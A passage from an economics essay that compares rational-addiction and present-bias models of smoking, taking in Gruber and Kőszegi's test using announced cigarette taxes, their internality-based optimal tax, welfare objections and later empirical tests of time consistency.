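Gruber and Kőszegi cite both high-school smokers' over-optimistic forecasts and self-binding as evidence of inconsistency, but these behaviors suggest different kinds of people. A teenager who confidently expects to stop has no reason to agree to a penalty for smoking, whereas the deposit contracts suggest smokers who are at least partly aware of their self-control problems. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, conclude that self-control problems are a plausible source of severely harmful addictions only when people are partly unaware of those problems.

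A consistent planner can also make a bad forecast if she does not yet know how hard it is to quit. Gruber and Kőszegi find this explanation unconvincing for adults. Of 46 million American smokers in 1993, 38 million had tried to stop, and the average smoker tried once every eight and a half months. It seems implausible to them that anyone would learn so slowly. Their judgement is reasonable, though they do not test it. It is less convincing for seventeen-year-olds, who have had little time to learn about quitting.

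Becker and Murphy already answered part of the point about regret when they compared smokers who want to quit to single people who want to marry, since a smoker may want to quit and still be waiting for a way to make it worthwhile. They also denied that rational addicts must be happy, arguing that people often become addicted because an event such as a death or divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone took the drug away.

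This fits the person in Skog's example with a δ of 0.7, who was pushed into addiction by stress and is waiting for a better patch. It explains her unhappiness and her interest in treatment. But it doesn't explain why anyone would be surprised by her own addiction, or why she would put down a deposit.

Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos dealt with the surprise in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (1995). In their model, people differ in how easily they become addicted, and nobody knows her own susceptibility until she has tried the drug, which for some is too late. Suppose that one person in five is like Skog's addict and that the other four can enjoy the drug at 100 per period indefinitely. With a δ of 0.7, starting is worth 319 on average and abstaining is worth 267, so starting is a sensible gamble. The susceptible person ends up with only 263, and she truly regrets starting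 because she would have abstained had she known.

Once she does know, though, continuing is still her best plan (233 against 227), and a fine is no more useful to her than before. Andrew Yuengert objects that rational addiction models in general, including Orphanides and Zervos's, explain some of what addicts do but not why addicts try to restrict their own options.

### Paying to avoid temptation

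Gul and Pesendorfer (2004) present the most serious challenge to the self-binding argument in *Harmful Addiction*. They argue that a consistent person can benefit from removing an option she would not take. In their model, her well-being depends on what she could have chosen as well as on what she chose, because resisting temptation is unpleasant.

Suppose a smoker values an evening without a cigarette at 10 and an evening with one at 7, counting the later harm. If there are cigarettes in the room, resisting them lowers the evening's value by 2. She resists and ends up with 8. She would have had 10 if the room had no cigarettes, so she would give up as much as 2 to be rid of cigarettes that she was never going to smoke. Now suppose that past smoking has made resisting harder, so that it lowers the evening's value by 4. Resisting would leave her with 6, so she smokes and gets 7, and she would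 give up as much as 3 for a room without cigarettes. She ranks the possible evenings, including what is in the room, the same way before and after she arrives.

Gul and Pesendorfer call consumption compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen had she been able to commit herself, and they call a drug addictive if taking more of it makes her more compulsive. They treat rehabilitation centres as places where a person pays to make drugs unavailable for a while. If rehab is expensive, she never goes and her consumption keeps rising. If it is cheap enough, she goes in and stays. At prices in between, she goes in for a single period, comes out, takes more and more, and goes back. She also binges just before she enters, because she knows the stay will spare her the loss of self-control that would otherwise follow.

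So someone with consistent preferences can pay for a penalty or a locked door. This weakens Elster's case against consistency but does little to support Becker and Murphy. Gul and Pesendorfer object that in the 1988 model the availability of a drug never makes anyone worse off, which rules out the problem of addiction from the start. In their own model, the smoker foresees her temptations correctly, so it can't account for the high-school seniors either.

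They also doubt that any evidence could show whether a person has one consistent self or a series of conflicting ones. That seems too pessimistic, because the two accounts predict different choices. A sophisticated present-biased smoker would pay to remove only the cigarettes she expects to smoke, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's smoker would also pay to remove those she is sure to refuse. In practice, though, it would be hard to find people who are quite sure they would refuse.

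Defenders of consistent choice can therefore explain unhappiness by stress, regret by bad luck and self-binding by temptation. Ole Rogeberg considers this a weakness. In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), he argued that theories of rational addiction are unfalsifiable and rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions, which economists justify with ad hoc stories. Gul and Pesendorfer make the related point that the 1988 model distinguishes harmful from beneficial addictions by when a person feels the benefits and harms, but her choices reveal only their discounted total.

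Rogeberg's charge is too strong against the 1988 model alone, which rules out, for example, anyone opening the Philippine savings account to stop herself from smoking. The charge is fairer against the whole family of theories, if economists can always add another assumption when one model fails. In his 2007–08 lectures, Elster defended the rivals of rational choice against a similar complaint, arguing that hypotheses such as hyperbolic discounting need not be arbitrary if one can deduce new facts from them. The same standard would suit Orphanides and Zervos's model, which implies that people who know their own susceptibility before they start should seldom regret starting.

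## Gruber and Kőszegi's alternative and the evidence from cigarette taxes

Becker, Grossman and Murphy's evidence that smokers look ahead came from yearly cigarette sales, which tended to be lower when the next year's price was higher. Gruber and Kőszegi accepted the conclusion but thought the evidence was poor. They devised a better test, but argued that even a good test of whether smokers look ahead cannot show that smokers' plans are consistent over time.

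### Problems with the earlier price tests

Smokers can respond to next year's price only if they can predict it. Most price changes within a state come from taxes, and legislatures enacted only 8 of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more before they took effect.

The 1994 study also measured wholesalers' cigarette sales to shops rather than how much people smoked. A smoker who expects a tax rise may smoke less but buy more, to stock up before the price goes up. Stockpiling matters less over a whole year because cigarettes go stale, but when a tax rise is close enough for people to foresee, they can also stock up for it.

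Gruber and Kőszegi's most serious objection is that falling demand may cause the price increases. Tobacco companies may raise prices when demand declines, or states may raise taxes to protect their revenue. A higher price next year would then go with less smoking this year even if no smoker looks ahead. In many other applications, economists take a correlation of this kind as a sign that their model has failed.

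In their 2000 working paper, Gruber and Kőszegi repeated the 1994 analysis with data up to 1997 and at first found much the same pattern. They then allowed each state its own trend in smoking. The estimated effect of next year's price shrank to less than its standard error, and the estimated effect of next year's tax changed sign, so a higher future tax was associated with more smoking now. The estimates were no less precise than before, and the effect of the current price remained.

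Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same method to milk, eggs and oranges and found that these seemed to be rationally addictive too. Their simulations showed that such false positives are likely when consumption of a good is similar from one year to the next, or when even a small part of the variation in its price is a response to demand.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the equation usually estimated, not to the theory. That equation relates this year's consumption to last year's and next year's. The best plan must satisfy it, but so do infinitely many other paths, on which consumption eventually explodes. Dragone and Raggi instead estimated the best plan itself, in which consumption depends on last year's consumption and on prices. Using the same Canadian data as Auld and Grootendorst, they found that cigarettes were addictive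 and that milk, eggs and oranges were not.

This is a good answer to the milk problem, but it doesn't deal with prices that rise because smoking is falling. Dragone and Raggi still treat a link between future prices and current consumption as evidence that people look ahead. They count a link in either direction, since a person who expects a price rise might either stock up or cut down.

### Taxes announced in advance

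In their own test, Gruber and Kőszegi used the gap between when a state enacts a tax rise and when it takes effect. This gap was at least a month for 68 tax changes. During that time, smokers can know about the rise without yet having to pay it.

This required monthly figures on smoking itself, which Gruber and Kőszegi took from American birth records. Since 1989, these have recorded whether the mother smokes and how much, for about 4 million births a year. Using data from 1989 to 1996, they related the women's smoking to both the tax rate in force and the rate already enacted, which differ only between the enactment of a tax change and the date it takes effect. They adjusted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from month to month.

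The coefficient on the enacted rate was −0.344, with a standard error of 0.142, so smoking fell before the tax rose. The women smoked about 1.8 percent less for each 10 percent that the coming tax would add to the price. The estimates imply that about half of the fall came before the new tax took effect, but they are too imprecise for much confidence in that share.

Sales, by contrast, rose before a tax increase. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would go from 10 to 35 cents in January. Sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to around 6. Shops may have done some of this hoarding, but ten of the twelve largest recent tax increases that Gruber and Kőszegi checked also applied to stock already in shops, so retailers had little reason to hoard. Hoarding also shows that people look ahead, but it makes sales a poor measure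 of how much people smoke when they expect a tax increase.

The fall in smoking remained when state trends were included, the check that had overturned the earlier result. The coefficient was −0.271, with a standard error of 0.117. Shops also did not seem to be raising prices early. Alaska enacted a 70-cent tax rise in May 1997, effective in October, and the price rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and 88 cents in the fourth.

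Some women may have become less willing to admit to smoking when a new tax was in the news. Gruber and Kőszegi found that announcing a tax had no effect beyond that of the size of the rise, but they concede that larger rises might bring more anti-smoking publicity. Women about to give birth are also an unusual group, since only 16 percent of them smoked, compared with 23 percent of adults, and pregnancy gives them a particular reason to think ahead about smoking.

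A myopic smoker would not cut down until the price had risen, so the result is strong evidence against myopic models, at least for these women. It fits Becker and Murphy's model, but also one in which smokers look ahead and then fail to keep to their plans.

### Adding present bias

Gruber and Kőszegi built such a model by keeping Becker and Murphy's utility function and stock of past consumption, dividing time into separate periods, and adding the present-bias factor β. They concentrate on the sophisticated smoker. In this model, a good is potentially addictive when

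α_cs > β × [δ(1 − d)² / (1 − δ(1 − d)²)] × (−α_ss)

As in the 1988 model, a good is addictive only if the pull of past consumption (α_cs) outweighs the growing harm (−α_ss). A lower β reduces the weight of the harm, so a person with present bias can become addicted to goods that would not be addictive to her without that bias.

Time-consistent and present-biased smokers both expect to smoke less after a price rise, which gives them the reason Becker and Murphy described for cutting down beforehand. Both also have a reason to smoke more now, while cigarettes are cheaper. A time-consistent smoker will cut down in advance whenever the good is potentially addictive, but a present-biased smoker will do so only if it is somewhat more addictive than that.

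Unlike the consistent smoker, the sophisticated smoker also normally holds back a little today so that her later selves will want to smoke less. If a higher price will restrain them anyway, she has less need to hold back. Gruber and Kőszegi suggest this could explain why some normally restrained people binge just before starting an important job.

The two models therefore differ only in the size of the responses they predict, and the difference is small. Suppose each period is a month, d is 0.6, δ is 1, and one more unit of stock raises a person's smoking by 0.7 units. By Gruber and Kőszegi's formulas, a time-consistent smoker's response to a permanent price rise starting next month is 47 percent as large as the response to one starting now. For a sophisticated smoker with β = 0.9, α_cs = 0.8 and α_cc = −1, the figure is about 43 percent. But a time-consistent smoker whose stock faded slightly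 faster would also show 43 percent.

In 2000, Gruber and Kőszegi proposed a test that could in principle separate the models by comparing responses to price rises one month ahead, two months ahead and so on, but they could not carry it out. Even when they grouped together all the months between enactment and effect, their estimate was only a little more than twice its standard error, and separate estimates by month were too imprecise to compare. They state that they have not proved that smokers are time-inconsistent.

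### Internalities and the size of the tax

In the rational addiction model, the government should tax cigarettes only for the costs smokers impose on other people. A present-biased smoker also imposes costs on her future self that she underweights when she chooses, and Gruber and Kőszegi call these costs internalities. They judge the smoker's welfare by her long-run preferences, which leave out the present-bias parameter β. She would use these preferences if she voted today on a tax starting tomorrow.

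They count only early death in estimating the harm to smokers. They start from a value of $6.4 million for a worker's life and put each year that smoking takes off the end of it at $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years earlier than non-smokers on average, so the loss comes to $30.45 for each pack smoked. That is about 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to others.

A smoker with a β of 0.9 ignores a tenth of this harm, or about $3.05 a pack. The best tax is lower, because a sophisticated smoker already holds back to influence her later selves. The formula is

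tax = (1 − β) × H × [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)]

where H is the harm per pack and λ is the effect of one more unit of stock on smoking. With H = $30.45, δ = 1, d = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, the top of the fraction is 0.32 and the bottom is 0.572. The tax is therefore 0.56 × $3.05, or $1.70 a pack.

Gruber and Kőszegi could not measure d or λ directly, and their model gives taxes from $0.33 to $2.89 depending on the values used. The lowest tax requires a stock that fades slowly (d = 0.5) and has a strong effect on smoking (λ = 0.9). Smokers would then adjust slowly to a tax, and the change in smoking from the seventh month to the thirteenth would be 74 percent of the change over the first six months. In the data it was about 13 percent, much closer to the 10 percent implied by the values behind the $1.70 tax. Gruber and Kőszegi therefore put the lower bound for the tax at roughly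 $1.

Gruber and Kőszegi compare this with an estimate of 33 cents a pack for the costs to other people, which excludes second-hand smoke and low birth weight. American cigarette taxes averaged 65 cents a pack. So if smokers are time-consistent and 33 cents is right, the tax was already too high, but by Gruber and Kőszegi's figures it should have been much higher.

The estimate of harm per pack could be too low, because it leaves out illness before death, or too high, because it attributes the whole difference in lifespan between smokers and non-smokers to smoking. The choice of β matters more. With the other values unchanged, a β of 0.7 raises the tax to about $5.70, and a β of 1 reduces it to zero. Gruber and Kőszegi chose 0.9 as a cautious figure by the standards of laboratory experiments, but their smoking data could not confirm it.

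Cigarette taxes take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. Gruber reports in *Regulation* (2002) that the poorest fifth of American families spend 3.2 percent of their income on tobacco, while the richest fifth spend 0.4 percent. He and Kőszegi argue in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002) that the taxes are still progressive for most parameter values in their model, because poorer smokers respond more to price and so gain more self-control. The argument holds only if β is below 1, and poor smokers who don't cut down still pay the largest share of their income.

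### Whose preferences count?

Smokers who want self-control might buy it privately. Gruber and Kőszegi doubt that the market can supply it, since any firm that sells a commitment gives other firms a reason to sell a way out of it. They also say that smoking is hard to verify in court, though the Philippine bank's urine tests suggest that a private contract can overcome this problem.

A different problem with a tax is that if it stops a present-biased smoker from smoking later, it benefits her present self at the expense of the self who has to abstain. In the example of the two cigarettes, preventing tomorrow's cigarette is worth 1.4 to her today, but tomorrow she would be 0.4 better off smoking it. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004), in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, make this objection to cigarette taxes generally. People want less self-control as they get older, because they have fewer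 later selves to restrain, and at the end of life they have no use for it.

Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla propose that smokers buy a licence when they start. The licence would commit a smoker to a cigarette tax later in life and entitle her to a fixed payment equal to the tax she is expected to pay. The payment leaves her later self no worse off, and because it doesn't depend on how much she smokes, the tax still discourages her from smoking. In the example, the later self needs compensation of 0.4, which today's smoker discounts to 0.28 because of her present bias, and today's smoker gains 1.4.

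A time-consistent smoker would neither want a licence nor have to buy one. But Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla acknowledge that a naive smoker would not want one either. This is a serious weakness of the licence, since most people start smoking as teenagers, who predict their own smoking badly. Gruber and Kőszegi's model implies that naive smokers should face an even higher tax than sophisticated ones, because they both underweight the harm and misjudge their future behaviour.

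Gruber and Kőszegi also partly answer Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla's objection by proving that a small tax makes every one of the smoker's selves better off if the government returns the revenue to smokers. Each self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less than she would like, and she gains because her other selves smoke less too. The proof doesn't extend to a tax of a dollar or more. The objection is therefore strongest against a large tax without refunds, which is the kind most smokers would face.

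Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, considers a looser standard, under which a policy can be justified if the selves who gain could compensate those who lose. By this standard, even a ban on a vice may be justified for a time-consistent person, provided she wants to borrow more than she can, so the case for intervening would no longer depend on present bias.

A critic replying to Gruber in the same magazine, which the Cato Institute publishes, rejects the whole approach and denies that even a person's future self should overrule her choices. The critic would rather not smoke, but wants that to be a free choice. This objection is weaker for a sophisticated smoker who would vote for the tax, but other smokers have to pay it too.

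### Attempts to separate the models

*Rational addiction and time-consistency* (Piccoli and Tiezzi, 2021) shows how to test for present bias using the version of the model in which the stock fades gradually. In this version, last year's and next year's prices directly affect this year's smoking. If smokers are time-consistent, the ratio of the future coefficient to the past coefficient should equal δ for both prices and smoking. Naive present bias lowers the ratio for smoking but not for prices.

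They estimated both ratios at about 0.98 or 0.99, using a survey that followed 4,675 Russian smokers between 2006 and 2018. They found no evidence of inconsistency (p = 0.991), and the highest β compatible with the estimated coefficients was also 0.991. With that β, Gruber and Kőszegi's formula would give a tax of about 15 cents instead of $1.70.

This is weaker evidence for consistency than it looks. The coefficients on past and future prices are each only about twice their standard errors, so the ratio between them is very uncertain. Piccoli and Tiezzi also estimate a ratio of about 0.2 from the same survey with the same control variables. The p-value is high because the two ratios happened to agree closely, which does not show that either is accurate.

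The test also leaves out sophisticated smokers, and it uses yearly data, although present bias mainly concerns much shorter delays. Another problem is that naive smokers' current smoking depends on how much they plan to smoke next year, but the survey records how much they actually smoked that year. The test is meant to detect the difference between the two.

Related tests have also failed to find present bias. In *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, Pierani and Tiezzi (2017) did not reject time consistency among Italian smokers. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in an earlier version of the Russian study also titled *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, adapted the test that Gruber and Kőszegi proposed in 2000 and did not reject time consistency either (p = 0.125).

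Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, compared Russian smokers aged 21 or under with those aged 30 to 65. They found no present bias in either group, but estimated a yearly δ of 0.54 for the young and 0.97 for the adults. If people really become this much more patient as they age, a young smoker will make plans for her forties that she no longer wants when she gets there, even if β is 1 throughout her life.

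Another approach is to ask whether taxes make smokers happier. A higher tax should make a time-consistent smoker worse off, but it may help a present-biased one. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan compared smokers' reported well-being with cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada. In *Regulation*, Gruber says they consistently found that smokers reported greater well-being where taxes were higher, though he admits this is not an ideal experiment. One difficulty is that taxes also change who smokes, as *Anti smoking policies and smoker well being* (2016) describes. If the unhappiest smokers quit after a tax rise, the remaining smokers will be happier on average even if the tax helped nobody.

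*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on Americans' smartphone use. The researchers told some participants in advance that they would be paid to use certain apps less for a limited period, and let others set limits on their own future screen time. The paid participants kept using the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming, but they cut down little beforehand. The self-set limits reduced use substantially. In the researchers' model, self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use.

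Becker and Murphy's planner would gain nothing from such limits, but Gul and Pesendorfer's smoker, who pays to avoid temptation, might want them. The weak response to the announced payments also fits poorly with Gruber and Kőszegi's model, since its smokers foresee how today's consumption will affect tomorrow's. By contrast, pregnant women cut down on smoking before a tax rise, so people may look ahead more carefully about cigarettes than about their phones.
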